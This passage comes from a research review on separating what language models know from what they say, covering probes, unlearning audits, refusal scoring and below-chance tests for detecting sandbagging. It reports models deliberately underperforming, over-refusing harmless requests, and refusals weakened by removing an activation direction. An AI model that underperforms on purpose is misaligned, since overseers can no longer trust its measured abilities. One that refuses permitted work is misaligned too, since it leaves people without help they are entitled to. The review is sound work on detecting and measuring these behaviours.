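Post-training had the opposite effect on negated statements, such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China." Probes separated true from false almost perfectly in every model (the highest d′ this test can register is 4.54). Yet Apertus's answers ranked false statements above true ones before post-training and ranked them correctly afterwards. A probe trained on plain statements may help explain this, because it also ranked the negated statements in reverse in the Apertus base model, as if it detected only whether the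 city and country match, regardless of the "not". The figures for the two Gemma base models are less reliable, because these models gave "True" and "False" a combined probability of only 18–32%.

Post-training made little difference on affirmative statements about varied facts. OLMo 2's answers already had a d′ of 1.79 on these statements, compared with 2.15 for the probe, so the readout had little room to improve.

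### Correct training that produces reversed answers

Laubrock found that probes trained on newspaper segments ranked the chat messages in reverse, with a median d′ of about −0.5. Features that marked AI writing in the news marked human writing in the chats. A model that applies one fixed rule to both can therefore do well on one and fall below chance on the other, so a reversed ranking doesn't require the model to have the right information and use it backwards.

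A training experiment on the OLMo 2 base model confirmed this. One version trained on 20,000 ordinary conversations and about 2,000 correctly labeled authorship judgments on news articles. Another trained on the same material, but with random labels on the judgments.

| Test texts | d′ after correct labels | d′ after random labels |
|---|---|---|
| Newspaper segments | 2.18 | −0.06 |
| Textbook summaries | 1.39 | 0.03 |
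| Chat messages | −0.58 | −0.21 |

Correct training on news thus pushed the answers about chats below chance. A probe trained on the chats still separated them about as well as before, with a d′ of 1.32 against 1.42 in the base model. The answers closely followed the news features. Across the 300 chats, their rank correlation with the scores of a news probe that Laubrock fitted to the base model was 0.68.

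The experiment doesn't explain the decline after the developers' own post-training, because the ordinary conversations alone did not reproduce it. A search of the fine-tuning data for OLMo 2 and a sample of the data for Apertus found thousands of requests to judge whether statements were true but none to judge authorship. This fits the idea that post-training helps where it supplies valid examples, but a pattern search of two datasets can't establish it.

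### Telling the model how common AI texts are

Laubrock also told the models what share of the texts came from an AI. An ideal observer adds the prior log-odds to the evidence from the text:

log-odds after reading = evidence from the text + ln(p/(1 − p))

Here p is the stated share, so raising it from 20% to 80% should add ln 4 − ln ¼ = ln 16, or 2.77 nats, to the log-odds of every text. This is a pure criterion shift because it leaves the ranking of the texts unchanged.

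The base models moved in the right direction but only by 0.18 to 1.40 nats. After post-training, five of the six moved too far, by 3.67 to 10.93 nats. The shift in the sixth, OLMo 3, hardly changed, from 1.17 to 1.21 nats. The overreaction is partly due to post-trained models giving more extreme log-odds to everything. It also depended on wording. The shift in the post-trained Gemma 3 4B fell from 10.65 to 5.61 nats when the sentence named the share of human texts first.

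In 14 comparisons, the model's answers varied enough for both the criterion and d′ to change. The criterion shifted reliably in all 14, while d′ changed reliably in only three, and its average change across the 14 was 0.10. In the base models, the criterion shift was nearly the same for every text, as the theory requires. In some post-trained models, it varied widely from text to text, so the stated share no longer acted as a simple change of criterion.

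### Where in the network the answers changed

To locate the effect of post-training, Laubrock combined the lower layers of one version of a model with the upper layers of another. Fine-tuning on example conversations had lowered Apertus's d′ on the textbook summaries from 0.43 to −0.04. A hybrid with the first 8 layers from the base model and the other 24 from the fine-tuned one scored 0.59. The reverse combination scored −0.50. The difference therefore came from the early layers, so the change was not confined to the final step before the answer. But both hybrids scored outside the range of the two original models, so combining layers also affected the scores.

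Another method, activation patching, runs one version of the model and replaces some of its activations with those of the other version. Giving the fine-tuned Apertus the base model's layer 16 activations for the words of the text left d′ near zero, at −0.11. Replacing the activations for the question after the text instead raised d′ to 0.41, close to the base model's level. OLMo 2 showed the same pattern.

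That result suggests an intact representation with an altered readout, but below layer 14, Apertus's activations for the text itself carried part of the change. In OLMo 2, inserting the fine-tuned model's activations at the words of negated statements into the base model at layer 12 transferred 82% of the repair. Fine-tuning had changed how OLMo 2 represents a negated statement, and the base model's upper layers could already read the new representation correctly. High probe scores before and after training therefore don't establish that only the readout changed.

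### Dividing the gap into parts

A gap between a probe and the answers doesn't show how much of the information reached the option scores. Peng and Nuchged (2026), in *Separating Decision-Rule Misalignment from Readout-Coverage Limitations in Speech Language Models*, measure this on models that listen to a recording and choose one of four emotions by letter. They compare four accuracies at the same answer token:

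- A_gen is the accuracy of the answer the model writes.
- A_opt is the accuracy of picking the letter with the highest logit.
- A_fit is the accuracy of a new linear rule, fitted to the differences between the four logits.
- A_state is the accuracy of a linear rule fitted to all the activations from which the model computes its logits.

The gap between the written answers and the activations then splits exactly:

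A_state − A_gen = (A_opt − A_gen) + (A_fit − A_opt) + (A_state − A_fit)

The terms measure the losses from replies that don't match the top-scoring option, from a poor decision rule, and from information that never reached the option scores.

For the model Qwen2.5-Omni on CREMA-D, a set of acted recordings, A_gen and A_opt are both 52.7%, so nothing is lost between the top option and the reply. A_fit is 73.3% and A_state is 87.1%. Of the 34.5-point gap between A_opt and A_state, 20.7 points come from the decision rule and 13.8 from information missing from the option scores. For Phi-4-MM on the same recordings, most of the gap comes from missing information. A better rule raises its accuracy only from 27.9% to 35.4%, while its activations support 72.2%.

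The decision part isn't the same as a criterion shift. The fitted rule can change the weight on each logit difference, or even reverse it, as well as add a constant. To isolate constant preferences, Peng and Nuchged average each option's probability p̂ over many recordings and add an offset to its logit:

b_k = −ln p̂_k + ¼ Σ_j ln p̂_j

If the four averages were 0.55, 0.25, 0.15 and 0.05, the correction would subtract 1.1 from the first option's logit and add 1.3 to the last one's. It does not use the correct answers, but it assumes that the four emotions are about equally common. The correction raised Qwen2.5-Omni's written accuracy by 13.9 points, about two thirds of the decision part, so a fixed preference among the options explains most of that loss.

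Peng and Nuchged did not test unlearned models, but an evaluator who can see a model's activations at an answer token can make the same measurements. The evaluator would fit both rules on some facts from the forget set, test them on others, and repeat the procedure on a never-learned model. Here are some invented results for a four-option test.

| Model | A_gen | A_opt | A_fit | A_state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
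| Never-learned | 30% | 30% | 32% | 35% |
| Unlearned, method A | 10% | 28% | 58% | 62% |
| Unlearned, method B | 27% | 27% | 33% | 60% |
| Unlearned, method C | 27% | 27% | 31% | 36% |

After method A, many replies are not valid letters, but the letter scores still contain most of the knowledge. After method B, the letter scores contain little more knowledge than the never-learned model's, but the activations contain much more. After method C, the model retains no more knowledge than the never-learned model, at least none that a linear rule can recover at this token.

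In the speech task, anger is the same category in every recording, but the right answer changes from one factual question to the next, so the fitted rules would have to predict the correct letter. A model that still knew a fact but no longer linked it to the answer's letter would then seem to have lost the fact. True-or-false statements avoid this problem.

### Information shared before and after unlearning

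Goel, Ritter and Gurevych (2026), in *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition*, compare a model's activations before and after unlearning. They measure how much the activations reveal about Y, which is 1 if a text belongs to the forget set and 0 if it doesn't. If the two kinds of text are equally common, the maximum is 1 bit. The information in the original model's activations B has two parts:

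I(Y; B) = unlearned knowledge + residual knowledge

Unlearned knowledge is the information about Y that only the original model's activations provide. Residual knowledge is what both models' activations provide. To estimate it, Goel and colleagues train a linear probe on the final layer of each model to predict Y, with a penalty if the two probes disagree. The residual is the entropy of Y minus the probes' average loss. These are the results for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on TOFU, in bits:

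| Method | Unlearned | Residual | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.22 | 0.41 | 0.63 |
| Gradient difference | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.67 |
| NPO | 0.48 | 0.26 | 0.74 |
| SimNPO, a variant of NPO | 0.67 | 0.14 | 0.81 |
| RMU | 0.81 | 0.08 | 0.89 |

A model retrained without the forget set had a residual knowledge score of 0.002. Gradient ascent left the most residual knowledge, even though its forget quality of 0.55 was far above the usual threshold of 0.05. In the Llama models, residual knowledge correlated with how well two attacks restored forgotten material, at 0.60 for further training and 0.45 for an attack on the activations. The correlations were lower, at 0.41 and 0.24, for a standard test of whether a text was in the training data.

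The sums in the last column raise doubts about the estimates. Every method started from the same original model, so I(Y; B) should be the same in every row, but it ranges from 0.63 to 0.89 bits. This 0.26-bit spread is nearly as large as the 0.33-bit difference in residual knowledge between gradient ascent and RMU.

The definition is also narrow, because Y records whether a text belonged to the forget set, not what the text says. A model might recognise a question about a forgotten author but be unable to answer it. The estimate is a lower bound, so although a high value is a warning, a low value doesn't establish that the information is gone. RMU's low residual fits poorly with Kaleem's relearning test on a smaller model, in which knowledge came back after RMU. Goel and colleagues tested only models that had learned the forget set through fine-tuning, and they offer no guarantee of removal.

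### Objections to probes

A probe learns from labelled examples, so it may learn the answers itself instead of finding them in the network. With thousands of activations as input, it can fit almost any small set of labels. The basic safeguard is to test the probe on new items, which must not share facts with the training set. Gekhman and colleagues removed training questions that also appeared in the test set. For questions about marriage, they also ensured that no person named in a training question was the answer to a test question, or the reverse. Laubrock kept all versions of a text together and also trained probes on shuffled labels, where their average AUC fell to 0.50.

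A probe may also rely on something that only correlates with the right answer. If it is trained on the model's own right and wrong answers to different questions, it may learn to detect which topics the model usually gets right instead of which answer is correct. Gekhman and colleagues therefore trained mostly on questions the model could answer, pairing each right answer with a wrong one to the same question. But they sampled the wrong answers at a temperature of 2, so some may have been odd enough for the probe to reject without any information about the fact.

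Simple baselines help expose such shortcuts. In Laubrock's study, a classifier that used only word frequencies separated the chat messages with a d′ of 1.73, better than the typical probe. The probe results therefore show that the activations retained information from the text, not that the models had special insight into authorship. In the speech study, the probe could have used loudness to identify the emotion. Peng and Nuchged equalised the volume of the recordings, which changed the probe's accuracy by at most 2.2 points. When they also removed whatever they could predict from 20 acoustic measurements, accuracy was still 35–75%, compared with 25% for guessing.

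For unlearned facts, the best baseline is again a model that never learned them, such as the retrained one in the information audit. Its residual was 0.002, so the wording of the forget-set texts probably did not reveal them.

Even a valid probe shows only that information is present, not that the model uses it. Peng and Nuchged tested directly whether the model uses emotional information by replacing part of its activations with those from a recording of the same speaker saying the same words with a different emotion. Replacing the part that feeds into the option scores changed answers up to 36 percentage points more often than a random replacement did. Replacing the emotional information outside that part changed answers at most 2 points more often than a random replacement.

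## Refusing and failing to know

Refusals can help test whether a model can tell harmful requests from harmless ones and whether it knows the answers it declines to give, but the same reply counts differently in each test.

| | Does it tell harmful requests from harmless ones? | Does it know the facts? |
|---|---|---|
| Signal | A harmful request | A true statement |
| Hit | Refusing a harmful request | Calling a true statement true |
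| False alarm | Refusing a harmless request | Calling a false statement true |
| What a refusal means | It is a hit or a false alarm | It leaves the question unanswered |

A good result on one question doesn't show how the model would do on the other. A model could refuse every harmful question about viruses because it recognises the topic, without knowing any of the answers. In the first column, c is the amount of evidence of harm that the model requires before it refuses, so a lower c means more refusals.

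### Refusing more and discriminating better

Suppose a model refuses 84% of harmful requests and 16% of harmless ones, which gives a d′ of 2. After more training, it refuses 93% of the harmful requests. If it still refuses 16% of the harmless ones, d′ has risen to 2.5. If it now refuses 31% of them, d′ is still 2 and the model has only become more likely to refuse requests in general. A test of only harmful requests gives 93% in both cases, so it can't show whether discrimination has improved.

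Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026), in *BioTIER*, paired 398 biology prompts that a model should refuse to answer for the general public with 144 that it should answer. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 96.4% of the first group, more than any of the other 51 models, but also 23.7% of the second. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives refusal rates of 64.6% and 2.8% for the Beam model on the same prompts. Under the simple normal model, Claude and Beam have similar d′ values (2.5 and 2.3, respectively) but very different criteria (−0.54 and 0.77), even though Claude is far ahead when judged by the first group alone.

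A change in Gemini 3.1 Pro looks more like better discrimination. Between May and July 2026, its refusals of the harmful prompts rose from 45.5% to 73.5%, while the rate at which it answered the harmless ones changed by no more than about 2 percentage points. But the result is hard to interpret because its false-alarm rate, the share of harmless prompts it refused, started at 2% or less. A pure criterion shift would have raised a rate of 2% to nearly 10%, a rise large enough to detect, but it would have raised a rate of 0.1% to only 0.9%, or about one more refusal among 144 prompts.

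The change also came mostly from a filter in Google's interface, which produced none of Gemini's refusals in May and nearly all of them in July. The d′ therefore describes the whole service, not the model alone.

It also depends on how the harmful and harmless requests differ. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) is designed so that a task's wording is a poor guide to its danger. Its 61 routine tasks come from published research and often contain alarming words. For example, one is to design molecules that bind to a cobra toxin, as antivenom researchers do. The hazard in the 46 hazardous tasks is hidden, usually in an attached file. One of these is to help produce an unnamed protein, which the attached sequence shows to be toxic.

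Wintermute and colleagues tested 16 combinations of a model and the software that runs it as an agent. Nearly all refused the routine tasks more often than the hazardous ones, which implies a negative d′. The two refusal rates correlated at 0.91 across the combinations, as they would if the systems differed mainly in their criteria. Most refusals came from providers' filters. With GPT-5.5, a filter blocked 40% of the routine tasks and the model declined 4%. Some refusals of routine tasks may be reasonable, since Wintermute and colleagues don't consider those tasks perfectly safe.

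### How system prompts change refusals

A system prompt is a set of instructions that a developer places before the user's request. In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026) kept the requests fixed and changed only these instructions.

They wrote eight families of prompts, each with a different priority: answering directly, refusing, asking for clarification, relying on evidence, obeying higher-priority instructions, distrusting quoted text, offering safe help, or treating harmful text as material to analyse. Each family had three levels of clarity, with three wordings at each level, making 72 prompts in total. Vague prompts only named the priority, explicit ones added conditions for applying it, and the clearest also specified what to do in doubtful cases.

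Ten models with public weights each responded to 600 unsafe and 250 safe requests under every prompt. To save money, Gupta and Tanwisuth used only 28 to 30 requests in the refusal analysis of three frontier models, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They calculated d′ and c for each combination of model, family and clarity, then measured how much each factor mattered with partial η²:

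partial η² = SS_effect / (SS_effect + SS_error)

SS_effect is the variation that the factor explains, and SS_error is the variation that no factor in the analysis explains.

| Factor | Partial η² for d′ | Partial η² for c |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 0.914 | 0.942 |
| Prompt family | 0.080 | 0.286 |
| Prompt clarity | 0.014 | 0.188 |

Models differed greatly in both d′ and criterion, while prompts mainly changed the criterion. Clarity had no statistically significant effect on d′. This fits Dong and colleagues' finding that steering can shift a model's criterion for using a tool.

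The average c fell from 0.553 with prompts that prioritised answering to 0.302 with prompts that prioritised refusing, and it fell for all 13 models. At the average d′ of about 2.4, this drop corresponds to refusing 81% of unsafe requests instead of 74%, and 7% of safe requests instead of 4%.

The largest change in d′ that Gupta and Tanwisuth report between families is 0.21, from 2.25 for evidence prompts to 2.46 for answering prompts. Doubling the change in c makes it comparable with the change in d′, because c is half the sum of two z values and d′ is their full difference. The doubled change in c is 0.50, about 2.4 times the change in d′.

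Some of the change in d′ may come from unequal spreads rather than a change in discrimination. The analysis also counts only outright refusals as hits, so a model that responds to a harmful request with a question scores a miss. Prompts that prioritised clarification raised such questions from 32% to 47% of replies, which could lower d′ even if the model recognised harm equally well.

The results for individual frontier models are imprecise. The set of 28 requests common to all 13 models contains only eight unsafe ones, so a different response to one of them moves the hit rate by 12.5 percentage points. But the main result doesn't depend on these models. In the ten models with full data, prompt family had a larger effect on c (partial η² = 0.360) than on d′ (partial η² = 0.063).

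The study also relies on another language model, Llama-3.1-8B, to label the replies without seeing the requests. This model gave the same label under three versions of its instructions for 75% of replies, and further model judges decided nearly all the rest. One person checked 105 replies from the frontier models and agreed with 69% of the final labels. Agreement was 18 of 21 on refusals but only 5 of 27 on replies that the person called safe help, and the judge had labelled six of those 27 as refusals. Such errors could distort comparisons between prompt families, because some families produce more safe help than others. Gupta and Tanwisuth also left out replies blocked by a provider's filter, although a user would experience these as refusals.

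### Making a model choose

An evaluator can test whether a model knows an answer it declines to give by asking the same question in a form that discourages refusal. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* compares open and multiple-choice versions of WMDP questions in two models with 8 billion parameters. Llama-3.1-8B declined some open questions in most of ten attempts, but it answered their multiple-choice versions correctly about as often as it did for questions it never declined. The refusals therefore did not indicate missing knowledge.

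The change came mainly from the instruction to reply with only a letter, not from the options. The researchers examined questions that the model usually declined in open form but answered correctly as multiple choice. When they showed the options without that instruction, the opening word of a refusal had a probability of about 0.5. Adding the instruction reduced it to about 0.05. Forced choice can therefore measure knowledge that a model withholds when it refuses, but it doesn't show whether the model would refuse in ordinary use.

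In *Decoupling Knowledge Forgetting and Refusal Learning in MLLM Unlearning*, Chen, Wen and colleagues (October 2026) applied forced choice to vision-language models trained to decline to answer. They taught Qwen3-VL-8B about invented people, each with a photograph and a biography, then tried to make it forget 5% of them.

Their method, forget-aware self-distillation (FASD), combines two kinds of training. Suppression training lowers the probability only of the words that state a fact, such as the person's name. Refusal training makes the model imitate a frozen copy of itself that is told in its prompt that it doesn't know the person. The researchers first remove the words of the true answer from the copy's predictions so that the model doesn't relearn them.

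They asked 120 four-option questions about the forgotten people, first letting the model decline and then taking the most probable of the four letters as its answer. They also tested a prompt that told the model to say "I don't know" and a steering vector, as two ways of producing refusals without changing the weights.

| Model | Correct when free to decline | Correct when made to choose |
|---|---|---|
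| Before unlearning | 61.7% | 64.2% |
| Refusal prompt | 0% | 43.3% |
| Steering towards refusal | 0% | 45.8% |
| Refusal training without suppression | 42.5% | 50.0% |
| Suppression without refusal training | 53.3% | 58.3% |
| Both (FASD) | 5.0% | 15.8% |

Random guessing on 120 questions would usually give a score between 17% and 33%. When it had to choose an answer, the model scored below that range only after FASD, and clearly above chance after every other method.

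The refusal prompt and the steering vector also show how much knowledge a forced-choice test can miss. Neither changed the weights, so the model still had everything it had learned, but its accuracy fell by about 20 points. If a model either knows an answer or guesses, the original accuracy of 64.2% corresponds to knowing 52% of the answers and the 43.3% under the refusal prompt to knowing 24%, so the test missed more than half of what the model knew.

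The answer margins are harder to interpret, because a model that is guessing also has a negative mean margin. The margin compares the right answer with the most probable of three wrong ones. If the four log-probabilities are independent and normally distributed with the same mean and standard deviation σ, the mean margin is about −0.85σ. The measured mean was +1.30 before unlearning, −0.24 with the refusal prompt, +0.16 with steering and −3.69 after FASD. A negative margin is evidence of suppression only if it is lower than that of a model that never learned the material.

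FASD's score of 15.8% is significantly below the 25% expected from guessing, mostly because of the order of the options. When Chen and colleagues asked each question four times with the options rotated, accuracy was 27.7%, compared with 56.0% before unlearning. There is also little sign that the model avoids right answers. In the original order, it ranked the right answer first on 19 questions, second on 36, third on 36 and fourth on 29, so always choosing the least probable option would score only 24%. The rotated score is consistent with guessing, but also with knowing up to about 9% of the answers, or more if the model's four answers to each question tend to agree.

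Chen and colleagues conclude that FASD removed the model's preference for the right answers, at least under the tests they used. Two of their other results make it doubtful that the knowledge is gone. Suppression alone lowered forced-choice accuracy by only 6 points and refusal training alone lowered it by 14, but the two together lowered it by 48. If suppression erased the facts, it should have lowered accuracy more by itself.

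The second result comes from reworded questions with altered photographs of the same people. The model scored 61% on these before FASD and 40% after, even though it was free to decline. Rewording alone left accuracy at 3.9%, so the altered photographs probably made the answers accessible again. Some of the 40% may come from guesses based on the pictures. Testing the original Qwen3-VL-8B, which had never learned about these people, could show how much.

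Chen and colleagues also tried prompts designed to get round the refusals, and accuracy stayed between 1.7% and 3.9%. A model that lacked the knowledge and guessed would score about 25%, so these scores suggest that the model was still refusing and the test counted each refusal as a wrong answer. Chen and colleagues instead interpret the scores as evidence that no knowledge remained to recover.

### How to score a refusal

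An evaluator can count a refusal as a wrong answer, leave it out, or report it separately. This choice can determine whether an intervention appears to lower or raise accuracy. Suppose a model answers all of 100 open questions and gets 60 right. After an intervention, it declines 50 and gets 40 of the other 50 right. Its accuracy falls from 60% to 40% if refusals count as wrong, but rises to 80% if they are left out.

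| Refusals count as | Before | After | Apparent effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 60% | 40% | Ability fell |
| Missing | 60% | 80% | Ability rose |
| A separate response | 60 right, 40 wrong | 40 right, 10 wrong, 50 declined | Unclear |

If the model had answered every question, its score could have been from 40% to 90%. A forced-choice test of the 50 declined questions would narrow this range. If the model knew 20 of those answers, it would know as much as before.

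Leaving refusals out gives a fair estimate only if they are unrelated to whether the model would have been right. This may not hold, because a change of wording can affect whether a model answers at all, so the items answered under one wording may differ from those answered under another. For this reason, *JudgeSense* (2026), a benchmark for language models that grade other models' work, also reports worst-case bounds like the 40% and 90% above.

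Counting refusals as failures to say "true" can make a model appear less sensitive than it is. Suppose a model calls 84% of true statements and 16% of false ones true, for a d′ of 2, and then starts refusing to judge a random half of all statements. Under this scoring, the rates fall to 42% and 8%, d′ drops to 1.2 and c rises from 0 to 0.8. Excluding the refusals keeps d′ at 2, which is correct here only because the model refuses at random.

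The biosecurity organisation SecureBio encountered this problem in April 2026 when testing a pre-release version of GPT-5.5. The model scored 64.7% on questions about dangerous human pathogens and refused almost none. Claude Opus 4 scored higher on the questions it answered, but it refused more than 90% of the full set. If refusals counted as wrong, its score would be below 10%. In *ABC-Bench* (2026), which tests biology agents, three models refused every sample of one task. Their score is 0 if refusals count as wrong and undefined if refusals are excluded, and neither result shows whether they can do the task.

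Whether to count refusals as wrong depends on the purpose of the test. *JMed48k* (2026), a benchmark of Japanese medical licensing questions, counts them as wrong because an exam rewards only correct answers, and separately tests what happens when models have to guess. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), which tests security agents, also counts refused runs as failures in one of its benchmarks and reports the refusal rate beside the score. These scores measure what a user would get. An evaluator looking for lost knowledge should report refusals separately and follow them up with forced-choice questions.

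All three approaches require a definition of refusal. In *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?*, Gondil (2026) asked models to predict whether they would refuse a request and then checked their replies. When partial refusals counted as refusals, GPT-5.2 predicted correctly 88.9% of the time and Llama 3.1 405B 80.0%. When only full refusals counted, GPT-5.2's accuracy fell to 56.8%, below Llama's 79.7%.

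Automatic refusal detection adds errors of its own. *Unlearners Can Lie* (2026) uses a word-pattern detector that treats any reply beginning with "No" as a refusal, even though "No" may be the right answer. In *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026), a search for typical refusal openings gave GPT-5 mini a refusal rate of 32.8%, while a judge assessing the full replies gave 20.9%. The model often began with a refusal and then answered. For Claude Opus 5, which refuses more conversationally, the search gave 7.0% and the judge gave 11.5%.

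SecureBio also found that GPT-5.5 sometimes stated a refusal and then completed part or all of the task. SecureBio excluded these runs from its refusal-corrected score even if they had earned marks, and so discarded direct evidence of ability.

### When refusing may be enough

If a model reliably declines to give dangerous answers, it may not matter whether it knows them. Yoon and colleagues object to calling this unlearning, but they accept that controlling a model's behaviour serves practical aims such as safety and product policy, often without access to the training data. Refusal can also depend on who is asking. Marshall and colleagues propose that verified researchers get answers to some questions that a model refuses to answer for the public. This would be impossible if the developer had removed the knowledge.

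Whether refusal is enough depends on who controls the prompt and the weights. In an ordinary chat service, the company controls the weights, the system prompt and any filters, and users control only their requests. Reliable refusal could be enough there if it also withstands determined attempts to bypass it. The company would have to keep testing, because these services change. GPT-5.5's refusal rate on the BioTIER prompts that a model should refuse fell from 67.2% to 52.3% between May and July 2026.

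A customer who builds a product on the same model may write the system prompt and fix the reply format. Gupta and Tanwisuth's results and the letter-only experiment show that both choices can change how often a model refuses, so a refusal rate measured in the chat service may not apply to the customer's product.

Someone with the model's weights can also weaken its refusals directly. In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, removing a single direction from Llama-3.1-8B's activations lowered its refusal rate on harmful requests.

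SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* adds that strong refusals in closed models give little protection if capable, permissive models with public weights are available. The best of the public-weight models tested refused only 47.1% of the prompts it should have refused. Unlearning has the same limit, since removing knowledge from one model doesn't stop people from getting it from another.

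## Deliberate underperformance and scores below chance

A refusal is easy to see, but a sandbagging model's wrong answer may look just like an honest mistake. Clinical neuropsychologists face the same difficulty when they test someone who may be faking a memory problem or other mental impairment, for example to win compensation after an accident. One of their methods is a forced-choice test, on which people who don't know the answers should score at about chance. A score reliably below chance therefore suggests that the person knows the answers and is avoiding them.

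### Testing a claim of memory loss

*Eliciting Response Bias Within Forced Choice Tests to Detect Random Responders* (Orthey, Vrij and colleagues, 2019) describes an early case. A patient had to remember a five-digit number for 5, 10 or 15 seconds, then pick it from a pair. The task was so easy that a five-year-old scored above chance at every delay. The patient scored at chance after 5 seconds and below chance after 10 and 15. Someone with no memory of the number would have got about half the answers right at every delay. The patient seems to have made more mistakes when the task looked harder.

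Examiners can also write questions about a particular event. *Adapting Symptom Validity Testing to Evaluate Suspicious Complaints of Amnesia* (1995) describes three people who claimed amnesia, two in assessments of their competence to stand trial and one in an insurance examination. The examiners wrote two-option questions about the supposedly forgotten material and compared the number of right answers with the number expected by chance. An evaluator can test an unlearned model in the same way, with questions about the forget set.

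Clinicians traditionally called these symptom validity tests. *American Academy of Clinical Neuropsychology (AACN) 2021 consensus statement on validity assessment* (Sweet, Heilbronner and colleagues, 2021) reports that most experts now call them performance validity tests and keep the older name for questionnaires about symptoms. The statement also uses "response bias" for any misrepresentation of ability, so the clinical term includes choosing wrong answers on purpose. In signal detection theory, response bias is a tendency to favour a response regardless of the evidence. Deliberately avoiding right answers doesn't fit that definition, because it requires using the evidence.

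### How low a score has to be

Suppose a respondent guesses independently on n questions with m options each. The probability of getting s or fewer right is

P(X ≤ s) = Σ_i C(n, i) × (1/m)^i × (1 − 1/m)^(n − i)

where i runs from 0 to s, and C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i questions out of n. The table gives the results for 100 questions.

| | Two options | Four options |
|---|---|---|
| Average score from guessing | 50 | 25 |
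| Standard deviation | 5.0 | 4.3 |
| Highest score below chance at the 5% level | 41 | 17 |
| Highest score below chance at the 1% level | 37 | 14 |
| Highest score below chance at the 0.1% level | 34 | 11 |

With two options, the cut-off at the 5% level is 41, because a guesser scores 41 or lower 4.4% of the time and 42 or lower 6.7% of the time. With four options, the cut-off is 17, because the probabilities are 3.8% for 17 or lower and 6.3% for 18 or lower.

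The four-option test is less sensitive because there is less room below chance. Suppose a respondent knows 30 of the 100 answers, avoids all of them and guesses on the other 70. The average score is 35 with two options and 17.5 with four. The respondent scores at or below the 5% cut-off 94% of the time with two options but only about half the time with four. Longer tests are more sensitive. On the 1,273 biology questions of WMDP, the cut-off is a score of about 22.9%, which is the average for a model that knows and avoids about 8% of the answers and guesses on the rest.

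A below-chance score is also weaker evidence that the respondent knows the right answers when each question has more options. With two options, recognising the wrong answer is enough to identify the right one. With four, a respondent who can spot one absurd option in every question could choose it each time and score 0 without knowing which of the other three is right. A below-chance score on such a test shows that the respondent has some information about the answers, but possibly much less than full knowledge.

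### Few false alarms and many misses

Pankratz and Erickson (1990) called below-chance scores the "smoking gun of intent", a phrase quoted in *Multidimensional Malingering Criteria for Neuropsychological Assessment* (Sherman, Slick and Iverson, 2020). In 1999, the same three researchers published influential criteria for malingering, or faking for an outside reward. These criteria defined a definite case by a score below a confidence interval of at least 90% around chance. With a 90% interval, that means 41 or fewer correct answers on 100 two-option questions.

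In 1999, a significant share of malingerers were expected to score below chance. Later research found that this criterion misses many, perhaps most, of them, so the 2020 update drops the "definite" category. A single below-chance score still counts as invalid test performance, whereas an examiner who relies on ordinary cut-offs needs at least two failed tests. The score doesn't reveal the motive, however, because people with factitious disorder also fake impairments deliberately, though not for money or another outside reward.

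In the laboratory studies that Orthey and colleagues cite, testing for below-chance scores caught 40–60% of the people told to fake an impairment and cleared about 95% of genuine performers. The meaning of a result also depends on how common faking is. With a hit rate of 50% and a false-alarm rate of 5%, 87% of those who fail are faking if 40% of the people tested are faking, but only 53% are if 10% of the people tested are faking. The 40% figure is the top of the range that Sherman and colleagues give for injury and disability claims. A pass is weak evidence of honesty, because 26% of those who pass in the group with 40% faking are also faking.

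Most misses occur because people mix right and wrong answers to appear to be guessing. To look for traces of this, Orthey and colleagues told students to fake red-green colour blindness and asked them to pick the green square on 100 trials. They then analysed the 73 students who said they had mixed their answers. Scores on the standard version of the test did not distinguish these students from simulated guessers (AUC 0.53).

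The order of their answers was more informative. Earlier research had found that people who try to produce a random sequence of two options switch between them about 60% of the time, compared with 50% in a random sequence. Counting the switches between right and wrong answers raised the AUC to 0.69. If every student had switched independently 60% of the time, the AUC would have been about 0.92, so many of them must have produced sequences that looked more random.

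Other students saw squares of varying faintness. Faintness makes no difference to someone who truly can't tell red from green, but for 27.8% of these students, the chance of a right answer rose or fell significantly with it, compared with 5% of simulated guessers. An evaluator could similarly check whether a model's error rate changes with how difficult a question looks, although a model with partial knowledge would also do better on easier questions.

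Using several tests catches more people but also produces more false alarms. *Rates of below-chance performance in forced-choice symptom validity tests* (Greve, Binder and Bianchini, 2009) compared three tests in 1,032 people with alleged brain injury, alleged toxic exposure or chronic pain. Several tests together were more likely than one to produce a below-chance score, and sections that seemed harder produced more such scores. Three independent tests, each at the 5% level, would flag about 14% of people who were only guessing.

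Clinicians mostly use higher cut-offs, based on the scores of people with real impairments. In *Using the yes/no recognition response pattern to detect memory malingering*, 16 of 20 people told to fake memory problems failed one memory test with such a cut-off, 14 failed another, and 18 failed at least one. None of the 20 people who answered honestly failed either test, but with so few people the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 14%. For a language model, the corresponding standard is the score of a model that never learned the ability or of another model known to lack it.

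### Below-chance scores without avoidance

The binomial calculation assumes that an ignorant respondent is no more likely to choose a wrong answer than chance would predict. Clinical tests nearly meet this assumption because their items are neutral, such as two five-digit numbers. Questions about science or history often have wrong answers that sound right. An ignorant model that picks a popular misconception on 30 of 100 four-option questions and guesses on the rest will average 17.5 correct answers, the same as the respondent who avoids 30 known answers. Giving the same questions to a never-learned model would distinguish the two cases, because that model would also choose the misconceptions.

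A preference for one letter can have the same effect if the right answers are unevenly distributed. A model that always answers A will score 12 out of 100 if A is right for only 12 questions, and a guesser would score that low about once in 1,000 tests. Option order also explained most of the below-chance score of Chen and colleagues' unlearned vision-language model.

Even when a model really does avoid right answers, it may not be doing so strategically. Unlearning with NPO can make a model rank right answers below wrong ones. A score below chance then shows that the model's answers still depend on which option is right, but the developers' training could have caused this without the model pursuing any aim.

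### Three small models told to do badly

In early work on sandbagging, van der Weij and colleagues showed that prompting or further training could make a model do worse on chosen tests while performing normally on others. Meinke and colleagues later found that some leading models underperformed without being explicitly told to. Neither study established how a sandbagging model chooses its wrong answers, and the below-chance test works only if the model avoids the right ones.

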